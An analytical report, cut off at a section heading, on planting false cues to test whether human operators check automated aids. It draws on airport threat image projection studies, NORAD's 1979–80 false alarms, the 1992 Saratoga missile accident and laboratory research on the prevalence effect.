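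The researchers divided each screener's test events at random into two halves, correlated the two scores across all screeners, and repeated this 10,000 times. Reliability rose with the number of events almost exactly as a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, says it should:

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of a test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. In the first half-year, 93 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. With 3.84 times as many events, or 357, the formula gives 0.9. Each further gain in reliability requires more events than the last.

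| Reliability | Events needed, first half-year | Events needed, eighth half-year | Average over all eight | Screeners with too few events, first and eighth half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 | 16% and 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 | 25% and 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 | 52% and 100% |

Screeners saw an average of 345 test images each in half a year. That was enough for 0.8 in most periods, but 0.9 required an average of 481. Even an airport that tests people thousands of times a week can therefore struggle to collect enough data for decisions about individuals.

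The test became less informative because the screeners' scores improved. In the first five half-years they detected fewer than 90% of the test images on average, but the rate kept rising, and the differences between screeners shrank as more of them approached a perfect score (a ceiling effect). Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

The rise is hard to interpret. Screeners may have become more skilled, the airport may have selected better ones, or screeners may have learned to recognize the test images. Each of the two libraries held about 1,000 images, with every item shown from four angles. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year, so many items must have stayed in use for years. The study had no comparison group working without test images, so it cannot show that live testing made anyone better at finding weapons.

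The main difficulty for the office of eight analysts in the running example is that they review too few items. An airport screener who sees 345 test images in half a year, at a rate of 2.9%, has looked at about 12,000 bags. An analyst reviews 300 nominations in that time, and at the same rate would see about nine seeded cues. If analysts differed from one another as much as the screeners did in the first half-year, 12 seeded cues would give a reliability of about 0.23, so more than three-quarters of the variation in their scores would be error. At one cue a month, reaching a reliability of 0.7 would take almost eight years.

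### Comparing test images with real objects

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at recognising test images. To check for this, Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The comparison covered nearly 1,200 tests of about 470 screeners.

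The screeners found the item in 79% of covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on test images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding it, which would raise a screener's detection rate from about 79% to about 85%. The difficulty of the covert test mattered far more. The odds of finding an item in the hardest grade were about an eighth of those in the easiest. However, the airport's staff reviewed the difficulty ratings after they knew the outcome, so they may have been inclined to rate a missed item as hard.

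This is the best available evidence that scores on live false items are related to performance on real ones. However, the researchers used test images from up to six months after each covert test as well as before it, so the results do not strictly show that the scores predict later performance. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues, which Buser and colleagues discuss, found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

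The airport also had no usable false-alarm rate, because its system did not separate false alarms from bags stopped for things like oversized bottles. Some of the link between results on the two kinds of test may therefore come from screeners' willingness to stop bags, which helps them on both. In Hofer and Schwaninger's data, the rate at which cabin screeners raised an alarm when there was no test image ranged from 0% to 19%.

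### How realistic the images look

If screeners can spot a test image because it looks fake, their scores will overstate how well they detect real threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 test images taken from 14 machines at the airport where they worked. At least 12 people rated each image. After correction for the extra missed images in the sample, 24% contained visible artefacts, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or that lay at an odd angle to neatly packed belongings. Implausible scenarios affected 26% of the images, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. In total, 34% of the images had at least one of these faults, and many had both.

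The software produced images with at least one fault 65% of the time when it projected the item onto loose belongings in a tray, compared with 8% when it projected it into a bag. A false item has more plausible positions among clutter. By the same logic, an invented launcher would probably look more convincing in a crowded vehicle park than alone in a field, though it would also be harder to dismiss.

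The faults seem to distort the scores less than one might expect. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same images in a simulated task. Items at an odd angle were somewhat easier to find, while items that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimated that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

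The correction is small, which suggests that artefacts cannot explain most of the gap between scores on test images and the 79% in covert tests. Familiar or easy items may account for more of it, or the covert tests may have been harder. Imperfect test images can evidently still be useful. None of the nine screeners interviewed for the 2022 study had noticed a delay or a noise from the machine that revealed a test. A seeded nomination would be harder to disguise because it comes with a history and supporting reports.

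### When almost every threat is a test

Immediate disclosure has a drawback. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as test images may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it projected nothing. The assumption is dangerous partly because every shift reinforces it. Real bombs are so rare at checkpoints that a suspicious shape is almost certainly harmless if it isn't a test.

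Seeded cues could teach analysts something similar, though less strongly, because a targeting aid makes real mistakes more often than passengers carry bombs. Suppose a conscientious analyst rejects 80% of wrong nominations and 5% of right ones. In an average month, this analyst sees 49 right nominations, one real mistake and one seeded cue, and rejects about four of the 51. Before the system reveals whether a rejected nomination was a test, the chance that it is false, whether seeded or not, is about 40%. Once the system reveals that it was not a test, the chance falls to about 25%.

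The analyst should lose some confidence but keep the same decision. If accepting a wrong nomination is 18 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the analyst should reject any nomination with more than about a 5% chance of being wrong. An analyst under pressure to clear a queue may still take "not a test" to mean "probably fine".

To guard against this, the airport requires a further inspection of the bag whenever a screener raises an alarm and no test image was shown. A military could likewise have a second analyst review every rejected nomination that was not a test, whatever the first analyst now thinks of it. Buser and colleagues also recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, so that screeners learn to expect threats that the software did not create.

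### A regulator's mystery shoppers

Live testing of this kind has also entered official advice on AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, worries about people who are supposed to review automated decisions but only approve them. In one example from its guidance, a hiring manager rejects a job applicant with a click because an automated process produced a low score. A draft ICO impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

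ICO's *Human review*, a guidance page for organisations that use AI, suggests "mystery shopping exercises" in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. It lists these only as an option to consider. The measures it lists for meeting the regulator's expectations include giving reviewers a manageable caseload and logging each time they override the AI, and why.

The suggestion is somewhat puzzling because the misleading information is meant for cases where "the human disagrees with the AI". Taken literally, this would test whether reviewers stand by an objection they have already made, and would miss reviewers who never object. The page gives no example, testing rate or results, so it shows that a civilian regulator finds the idea acceptable in principle but not that it works.

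In hiring, as in targeting, an invented item is safer than a false label on a real one. Carelessly rejecting an invented applicant would hurt nobody, but a real applicant given a false score could miss out on the job unless the testers stepped in.

The ICO page's suggestion appears under a heading about stopping reviewers' mistakes from corrupting the AI system's later decisions. Seeded cues pose a similar risk if a targeting aid learns from analysts' responses. Testers then have to keep the responses to seeded cues out of its training data, or the aid may learn from targets that never existed.

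### From the checkpoint to the targeting cell

Threat image projection is the largest and best-studied case of live testing with false items. It changes the evidence that the screener has to search, whereas a seeded cue changes only what the aid reports about the evidence. The X-ray machines in the study by Buser and colleagues did not detect explosives automatically, so the screeners had no such recommendation to trust too much. Their scores are therefore good evidence of how well they searched, but provide very little evidence about automation bias.

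The airport method suggests a way to test whether analysts catch what an aid misses, without withholding a real detection. Testers could merge a false launcher into raw imagery, make sure the aid does not flag it, and see whether the analyst finds it. However, an analyst who found it would then nominate a target that doesn't exist, so the system would have to disclose the test at that moment, as airport systems do at the checkpoint. It would also have to keep the altered image away from anyone else who might use it.

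Failing a test is more dangerous in military targeting than in airport screening. If a screener misses a projected gun, the bag goes onto the aircraft with no gun in it, as it would have without the test. But if an analyst fails to reject a seeded nomination, a false target moves one step closer to a strike. The tests are meant to find analysts who have stopped checking, and those analysts will pass the false nomination on, so withdrawing it has to work most reliably when the analyst fails.

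A false item is also easy to withdraw at a checkpoint. The system discloses the test within seconds, the bag can wait while the screener looks again, and nobody fires a weapon in response to the X-ray image. The analysts' office could do something similar by disclosing a seeded cue as soon as the analyst clicks "accept" or "reject", before the nomination leaves that screen. However, such a test would not show how officers further up the chain respond. For the missile battery, a disclosure that takes a few seconds could use up much of the time available for a real decision.

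Some of the airport's practices could carry over to military operations. The screeners knew that test images were used to monitor their performance and still missed a fair number of them, so a military could announce that it seeds cues and keep only the timing secret. It would need a large stock of false items, and would have to add new ones regularly and retire the easiest. It would also need some equivalent of the covert tests to check that the scores reflect how well analysts detect real threats. On a training range, it could park real decoys that its aid tends to misread and see whether analysts with high catch rates are more likely to notice the errors, which would require no false data in a live system.

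## How simulated threats have been mistaken for real ones

The software that projects a false weapon at an airport checkpoint removes it within seconds, but designers of military warning systems want a threat that appears on one screen to reach every other headquarters at once. Between 1979 and 1992, US forces several times mistook tests, drills and line checks for real threats. These incidents were not tests of whether crews checked their cues, but they show how the label that marks a threat as false can get lost, and what it then takes to stop people from acting on the threat.

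### A test attack on live screens, November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian organisation, watches for missile attacks from a command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. In 1979 engineers were still developing its main computer system, the 427M, and tested it without fully isolating the tests from the live warning system. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but didn't get one because of a lack of funds, according to a document in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

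On 9 November, a simulated Soviet attack from one of these tests appeared on NORAD's live display. The system automatically forwarded it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo included in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, noticed evidence inconsistent with a real attack. The early-warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars that should have been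 tracking them had detected none. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, an emergency call one level below the one that brings in the president. Participants judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alert.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different times: the test data reached the operational side for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to declare that no attack was under way. If those times are right, people kept treating an attack as possible for about five minutes after the false data stopped. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

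Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused the false alarm. His letter to the Air Force chief of staff summarised the review, which has since been declassified. Investigators spent four months on the incident and ran their last test on 14 February 1980, but they never reproduced the way the equipment had failed. Even so, the usual story is that someone at NORAD loaded a training tape by mistake. Newspapers printed it at the time on the basis of Pentagon briefings, and Wright (2015) repeats it in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Wright also says that bomber crews went to their planes, which contradicts Brown's memo.

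A test tape may still have been involved, since the State Department told NATO allies that NORAD had transmitted part of one by mistake. But a tape leaking into the live system during a test is a different failure from an operator picking up the wrong reel. More careful operators might be enough to prevent the operator's mistake, but if test data can reach the live system by a route that nobody can find, the safest remedy is to separate the two systems.

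As an immediate remedy, Brown forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without first coordinating and warning everyone concerned. This suggests that some people who saw the attack on their screens did not know about the test. Brown assured Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated".

By then, news of the false alarm had reached Moscow through the newspapers. On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". If a seeded cue spreads beyond the test, testers can debrief their own crews, but they would find it harder to convince an adversary that it was only a test.

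### Two supervised tests in March 1980

Less than four months after Brown's assurance, test data entered the warning system as real data twice in two days. A general was monitoring the test both times.

On 5 March, engineers were checking a new PAVE PAWS radar on the US west coast, built to detect submarine-launched missiles and not yet in service. Two simulated runs went well, but during a third, which began at 19:44 GMT, the radar's computer classed one of the simulated targets as real and reported it to NORAD. Staff there recognised the error immediately. By 19:45 they had convened a missile display conference, the lowest of the three levels of emergency call. According to a memo in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), the participants had followed the directives and checklists exactly. The software had lost the label marking the target as simulated at the step where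 it sorts simulated targets from real ones, so more careful staff would not have prevented the error.

The next day's test involved an early-warning satellite, NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon, and its organisers took much greater precautions. They gave all participants and users 72 hours' notice, switched on lights at NORAD to show a test was in progress, and kept a voice line open to every user. At about 19:00 GMT, someone at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and the station transmitted test data as if it were real. According to the Joint Chiefs' memo, the operator in Australia was to blame. According to a second memo, from the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, an operator at Buckley in Colorado gave the wrong order.

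No military forces reacted to either error. On 6 March this was largely because everyone who received the false data already knew about the test and could hear the organisers on the line. Testers who plant a false cue cannot warn the operator they are testing. They could warn everyone further down the reporting chain, but then the test would not measure how well those people check what the operator sends them.

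### Line checks that became attack reports, June 1980

The false alarms of June 1980 began with routine line checks, not a simulated attack. NORAD's command post sent the other command posts a continuous stream of messages to confirm that its lines to them were open. The designers had given these messages the same format as a real attack warning, and the only difference was that the spaces for the number of missiles contained zeros.

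A 46-cent chip then began to fail in the equipment that assembled the messages. It replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so 000 missiles could become 002 or 200. The errors were random both in where they appeared in the message and in which command post received them, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate investigation.

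At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, where the screens showed nothing unusual, because NORAD had no display of what its own equipment was sending out. SAC's duty controller ordered the alert crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. The missiles disappeared from SAC's display, which after a while showed intercontinental missiles instead. The Pentagon's display then showed an attack from submarines.

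Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the missile counts didn't follow a pattern that a real attack would produce. The counts also differed between command posts. A NORAD talking paper, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), notes that the posts showed different numbers of missiles at different times, with sudden jumps to counts such as 200 and 2,000.

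But the precautions continued after the officers had stopped believing in the attack. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Convening one automatically triggered further precautions, including preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours. The president's airborne command post had already taxied into position, according to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, sent to the Pentagon. In a seeded test, withdrawing the false cue could fail in a similar way if the orders it triggered reach some units before the message that ends the test.

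NORAD then looked for the fault by running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June. On the afternoon of 6 June it reproduced the error, but the command posts were still connected, so SAC and the Pentagon again received reports of an attack. SAC's crews again started their engines. Unlike the first alarm, this one was a side effect of a deliberate test on a live system.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that accounts of the events differ. For example, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists the second alarm among the threat assessment conferences. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the day of the alarm, says that officers contained it below that level. There is also some doubt about the chip, because Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had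 been unable to make it fail again.

The officers who dismissed these warnings had plenty of practice. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. An air-defence crew that rarely sees a false track would have less experience to draw on. But long practice at dismissing warnings may also lead crews to stop believing real ones.

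### What NORAD changed

After the November alarm, NORAD finally got separate test computers. The $16 million facility was away from Cheyenne Mountain and had no electrical connection to the computers there. It was a functional copy of the live system, so engineers could use it to simulate attacks without any risk that a command post would see them. It began limited operations in September 1980. GAO concluded that this kind of false alert should not recur, since NORAD no longer tested software on the live system.

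The June alarms led to a new format for line checks, which now reported only the state of the communications link. The messages had no space for missile counts, so a faulty chip could no longer turn one into an attack report. Any message that did contain missile counts set off an alarm at NORAD, which also gained a display of its outgoing messages. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any indication of an attack, but now, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's report with sensor data first.

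That last change would help a seeded test, because it puts an independent check before the first action. The other two changes are harder to reconcile with seeding. NORAD spent $16 million to keep false attacks out of the live system and redesigned its line checks so that nobody could mistake them for warnings. A seeded cue has to be inside the live system and look real, so a military that wanted to use one in missile warning would have to make an exception to both rules.

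### USS Saratoga and TCG Muavenet, 1992

The NORAD alarms killed nobody. Twelve years later, a naval drill went wrong in 15 minutes. The missiles were live, and the missile crew had no independent sensor to consult.

On the night of 1 October 1992, the US aircraft carrier Saratoga was in the Mediterranean for a NATO exercise. In a new phase starting at midnight, some of the allied ships would play the enemy. Three of these, including the Turkish warship Muavenet, were about three miles away. At about 20:30, the officer in charge of Saratoga's Combat Direction Center, from which officers direct the ship's weapons, arranged a simulated Seasparrow missile attack on the three ships. The ships and missiles were real and only the hostility was simulated, so this was a case of a false label on a real object.

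The officers in the centre knew it was a drill, but nobody had briefed the sailors who operated the missile system. They were asleep when the calls to man their stations began shortly after 23:30. One of them gathered from the supervisor's words that it was an exercise. But the crew had never had an unplanned missile drill in the middle of the night, and they soon got a second call to hurry. An account by the US Naval Safety Command, based mainly on the Navy's court of inquiry, makes it possible to reconstruct what followed on each side.

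| Time | Combat Direction Center | Missile mount at the stern |
|---|---|---|
| 23:45 | The target console operator arrives, gets no briefing and has no headset | A lieutenant phones the two operators, whose tone makes them think the threat is real |
| 23:52 | The console operator, now with a headset, designates three ships as targets | The operators track the ships without knowing whose they are |
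| 23:54 | Officers have approved a request to "arm and tune" the missiles | The operators hear the order, ask if it is real and get the answer yes |
| 00:00 | | They assign seven missiles |
| 00:03 | The tactical action officer gives the order to engage | |
| 00:04 | | They fire two missiles |

When the console operator reported the launch, the reply was "it's an exercise, it's all an exercise!" The missiles hit Muavenet's bridge 17 seconds after launch, killing five Turkish sailors, including the commanding officer, and seriously injuring 13.

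Ten minutes before the launch, one of the two operators in the mount heard the order to arm the missiles and asked, "Is this the real thing?" That question should have prevented the launch. But the communications network connected the mount only to the console operator in the centre, who replied that it was. He or she did not ask the officers, who were in the same room and knew the answer.

The console operator had some grounds for this belief. No officer had used the word "exercise" or "simulated", and one had ordered the crew to "take" the three ships, a term for real engagements. Above all, the officers had given permission to arm and tune. The missile crew had learned in training that this command came only before an actual firing, so they heard it as confirmation that the order was real. The officers who approved it thought they were running a drill and did not know what the command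 meant.

Asking a colleague helps only if the colleague has other information. The console operator was relying on the same misleading orders as the sailors in the mount, so the operator's answer could not confirm those orders, just as an aid's confidence score cannot confirm that the aid is right. The court of inquiry found that the operators in the mount had no independent way to tell whether a target was friendly, and that the firing was not due to any error by the operator who pressed the button. At NORAD, however, officers could compare the warning with data from satellites and radars that the false data had not affected.

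The main problem seems to have been procedure rather than skill. An inspector had rated Saratoga's Combat Direction Center the best he had seen on a carrier, but the ship had no checklist for drills without firing and no standard vocabulary to distinguish a drill from a real engagement. Similar failings had already caused an accident in a 1987 exercise, when a jet from Saratoga shot down a US Air Force aircraft that was playing the enemy. The court recommended standard terms, a checklist, and equipment that would let officers in the centre override the missile crew. Naval Safety Command reports that the Navy has since improved its equipment and procedures, but that near misses with the same causes still occur.

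Anyone who seeds false cues in a live operation will eventually be asked, as the missile crew asked, whether this is a test. A truthful answer gives the test away, but a lie, or an answer from someone who doesn't know about the test, defeats one of the few checks available to an operator without independent evidence.

### Simulated aircraft in F/A-18 cockpits

The US Navy has examined such risks both after accidents and before introducing false objects. It wanted to train F/A-18 fighter pilots by adding simulated aircraft to the radar and sensor displays of real jets in flight. People in ground simulators would fly some of the simulated aircraft, and computers would generate the rest. For *A Multi-Year Study of the Safety and Training Impacts* (Sherwood, Neville and colleagues, 2015), researchers interviewed 31 people, mostly current or former military pilots, about what could go wrong.

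The researchers identified 49 hazards from the interviews and grouped them into five categories. Two of the researchers rated each hazard for severity and probability and combined the ratings into a risk code from 1 (critical) to 5 (negligible). They rated the new system with and without the safeguards the interviewees had suggested, and compared it with existing training, in which all the aircraft are real. Each category takes the code of its worst hazard.

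| Category | Risk compared with existing training | Code before mitigation | Code after mitigation | Back to the existing level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying within visual range | Higher | 1 | 1 | No |
| Cockpit displays and controls | Higher | 1 | 2 | No |
| Realism of the simulation | Higher | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Management of the exercise | Unchanged | 1 | 1 | Not applicable |
| Cockpit technology | Unchanged | 3 | 3 | Not applicable |

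Simulated aircraft raised the risk in three categories, and the proposed safeguards brought only one of them back to its existing level. The main danger within visual range was a mid-air collision, particularly if a pilot met a mixed group of real and simulated aircraft and lost track of the real ones. The risk codes are expert judgments about a system the Navy was still planning. One severe hazard is enough to keep a whole category at code 1, so the table does not show how many of the 49 hazards the safeguards would reduce.

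Most interviewees opposed the obvious safeguard of giving simulated aircraft their own symbol. They considered it artificial, often citing the saying "train as you fight". Testers hide seeded cues for the same reason. Interviewees were more willing to accept a switch that would let an overwhelmed pilot clear all the simulated aircraft from the display.

If simulated aircraft have no distinct symbol, even removing one can be dangerous. Real aircraft sometimes vanish from radar because they have manoeuvred, jammed it or crashed. A pilot who sees a track disappear may therefore fixate on the radar or the view outside, searching for an aircraft that never existed, and miss a real one. Some interviewees wanted a radio call whenever the organisers removed a simulated aircraft, while others suggested that it should turn away before coming within 10 to 30 nautical miles. The analysts in the running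 example can withdraw a seeded cue by deleting a line from a queue, but a silent deletion could leave a pilot or an air-defence crew, at a critical moment, trying to work out why a track vanished.

The researchers also describe two ways the jet's software or its pilot could confuse real and simulated aircraft. The software might combine radar data from a real aircraft with a simulated track, an error similar to the one at the PAVE PAWS radar. Or a pilot who had lost track of whether the system was in training mode might treat a real aircraft as simulated. Sherwood and colleagues consider both errors unlikely, but the second would be the reverse of the Saratoga accident, because the pilot would mistake a real threat for a drill.

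The Navy study's firmest requirement is that the jet's software should not display simulated aircraft if active weapons are on board. The data link might add a second barrier by blocking any firing data. A similar lock on Saratoga's launcher would have prevented the strike on Muavenet. But such a lock is possible only in training, because a crew in a live operation needs its weapons. A test that injects false cues into a live operation therefore has to go without this safeguard.

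### How often a designed test might escape

These cases can't be used to calculate how often simulated threats escape from tests. People investigated them because something had gone wrong, and tests that ended without incident left no comparable record. Hart and Goldwater found that until June 1980 NORAD had not even kept records of false data caused by its own equipment, though its spokesmen thought this might happen two or three times a year. The March 1980 tests come closest to a designed test, since they had supervisors and written procedures. There were two leaks in two days, but a failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many similar tests went well.

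The best evidence that such mistakes can be prevented comes from the unit that now keeps test data out of the live warning system at Cheyenne Mountain. *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, a military public-affairs article by Smith, reports that the unit sets up about 150 test and exercise configurations a year and has had no incident since its creation in 1980. If it had kept up that pace for 30 years, it would have completed 4,500 configurations without an incident, and the true incident rate would very probably be below one in 1,500 configurations.

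This figure warrants caution because it depends on a unit's description of its own record, in an article that gets parts of the 1979 story wrong. Smith says nuclear forces were preparing to respond, which Brown's memo contradicts. More importantly, the unit succeeds by keeping test data away from live users, and it keeps all participants on a conference call so that everyone knows what is happening. Its record shows that a military can separate simulated threats from live operations very reliably, but not how reliably it could withdraw a false cue after deliberately showing it to an operator.

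A planned seeded cue would have some advantages over the accidents. Testers could insert a single cue instead of 1,400 missiles. They would also know what they had inserted and could watch it throughout, whereas NORAD spent months trying to find out what had happened. But implausible numbers and conflicting displays helped officers recognise the false attack in June 1980, and testers who want a realistic cue would remove such clues. Operators could then recognise the cue as false only by checking the source evidence.

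Even a low escape rate could add up across a large force. If one seeded cue in 1,500 escaped, the office of eight analysts, each given one cue a month, could expect an escape about every 16 years. A force of a thousand analysts tested at the same pace could expect eight a year. Most of these escapes might be as harmless as the leaks of March 1980, provided someone further along checked the cue before anyone fired.

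## Effects of false cues on decisions and on trust in the aid

Even if testers withdraw every false cue before it affects the operation, the operators still remember the tests and may treat the next real cue differently as a result.

### The prevalence effect

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they know what they are looking for. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In visual search experiments, making a target rare can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%. For an analyst checking a decision aid, the rare thing is a wrong nomination. If the aid is right 98% of the time, only one nomination in 50 is wrong.

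*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which few images contained a target, most often 2% to 5%, with searches in which about half did. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before they reported one. Their response criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from everything else did not reliably change. The shift did not differ significantly for professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. The true average may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

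These results give some reason to hope that seeding would improve live checking as well as measure it, because analysts who meet more wrong nominations should become more willing to reject them. But the results also suggest that the analysts' judgement would not improve.

In the running example, eight analysts review 400 nominations a month, of which eight are wrong. Suppose regular seeding changes their behaviour as follows (the second column is an illustration, not a measurement):

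| | Before seeding | After seeding |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong nominations rejected (H) | 80% | 90% |
| Share of right nominations rejected (F) | 5% | 12% |
| d' | 2.49 | 2.46 |
| c | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Real errors caught each month | 6.4 of 8 | 7.2 of 8 |
| Right nominations rejected each month | 20 of 392 | 47 of 392 |

The team's d' hardly changes, although the catch rate rises by ten points, which a commander would probably report as a success. Each month the team stops less than one extra wrong nomination and rejects about 27 more correct ones, or 34 for each additional error it catches.

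That would still be a good trade for a commander who thinks accepting a wrong nomination is 100 times as bad as rejecting a right one, but not for one who thinks it is 18 times as bad. Either commander, though, could first try telling the analysts how cautious to be.

One seeded cue per analyst per month is also a low rate, raising the share of wrong nominations from 2% to about 4%. In theory, even this increase matters. An analyst who adjusted the threshold perfectly to the new mix, and who considered missing a test as bad as missing a real error, would reject 87% of wrong nominations and 9% of right ones. But in the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the shift in threshold grew by only about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. If the same held between 2% and 4%, the analysts' threshold would move by about a tenth of a standard deviation,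 which a commander would be unlikely to notice. This is an extrapolation, since the studies compared rates at least 25 percentage points apart.

### Catch trials in the laboratory

Researchers have tried many ways to make people better at finding rare targets, mostly without success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes one team that tried seven methods. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

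Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether catch trials, which are extra images that always contain a target, could replace the second reader who checks every mammogram at an Australian screening service. Each reader would see half as many real images and spend the time saved on catch trials. In the simulation, this raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The researchers told the participants, mostly undergraduates, about the catch trials because a clinic could not deceive professional radiologists.

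In the more realistic of two experiments, participants looked for fuzzy discs that resembled tumours. With catch trials they seemed to find more of the discs, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d' stayed roughly the same. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial. However, the experiment did not isolate the effect of catch trials, because each image had two readers in the standard arrangement and only one in the new one. Keeping d' level with fewer readers per image might even count in favour of catch trials. Also, only 14 people did the initial reading.

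Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with known targets or known answers, followed by feedback, raised detection in the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The researchers infer that participants became better at finding targets and did not simply become more willing to report them.

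They may be right, but false alarms were so rare that a change of threshold would have been hard to see. In their fourth experiment, detection rose from 69% to 74%. If false alarms had started at 1%, a change of threshold large enough to explain that whole rise would have increased them to only about 1.5%.

More importantly for seeding, they also found that when participants had to look for both Ts and Os but every added display contained the same letter, participants got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment may explain this. Participants looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the added displays, but did not inspect more items before giving up.

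If testers always seed invented launchers, analysts may learn to spot those and still overlook shifted coordinates. Their catch rate would rise anyway, because testers would be scoring them on the error they had practised. Letters are much simpler than satellite images, and Becker and colleagues leave open how far the benefit would spread in realistic work. Until someone finds out, testers should report a separate catch rate for each kind of error.

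Both teams also added targets far more often than a live unit could accept. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a target, which brought the share of displays with a target to a quarter. Adding fewer targets may not have a lasting effect. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off over a few dozen images, and an analyst who reviews 50 nominations a month would see that many before the next seeded cue.

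Becker and colleagues cite field research in which airports that used threat image projection improved their detection rates compared with airports that did not. Screeners also said the test images made the work more engaging. This is encouraging, but the higher detection rates could have come from better judgement or just from stopping more bags.

Feedback about the tests can also distort decisions. Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated mammography task in which feedback exaggerated how many cancers participants had missed. Participants became so ready to report cancer that the usual prevalence effect reversed. A monthly bulletin that listed only the seeded cues a unit missed might have a similar effect, so testers should also list any correct nominations they know the unit rejected.

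Operators may also start looking for tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that an airport screener who concentrates on spotting fakes might miss a real threat. Similarly, an analyst might study a nomination's file name and history when the real error is in the imagery.

### When a crew takes a real warning for a test

The main danger for a crew that watches for missile attacks is that they will stop believing warnings. Real attack warnings are rare. If one comes each year and testers add a false one every week, only 1 in 53 warnings, about 2%, is real. By contrast, most nominations in the analysts' office are right, so analysts still have good reason to take the next one seriously after an extra false one.

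The crew can overcome this only with strong evidence from elsewhere. Suppose a second sensor shows something 100 times as likely in a real attack as in a test. The odds then move from 52 to 1 against an attack to about 2 to 1 in favour, so the crew can be about 66% sure. To be 95% sure, it would need evidence about 1,000 times as likely in a real attack as in a test. A headquarters with satellites and several radars might have such evidence, but a missile battery with one radar and a minute to decide probably would not.

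Less frequent testing would help, but it would soon produce too few results to be useful. With one seeded warning a year, half of the warnings would be real, but the testers would need 20 years to collect 20 results.

The tests would also train crews in the wrong response. An airport screener should treat a projected image of a gun as they would a real one, so every test is practice for a real threat. But a warning crew should dismiss a seeded attack, so fifty-two times a year it would practise disbelieving an attack warning and be told it had done well. Testers could reduce the problem by scoring whether the crew consulted its other sensors instead of whether it dismissed the warning.

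A week after the false attack warning of 9 November 1979, Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that "false alerts of this kind are not a rare occurrence" and that he found the complacency about handling them disturbing. His memo, published by the National Security Archive, was about the planned reply to Brezhnev, so he may have been thinking more of officials in Washington than of crews. Bomber crews still started their engines in both alarms of June 1980, but they were following orders, so their response is weak evidence of whether they believed the second warning.

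### Studies of the cry-wolf effect

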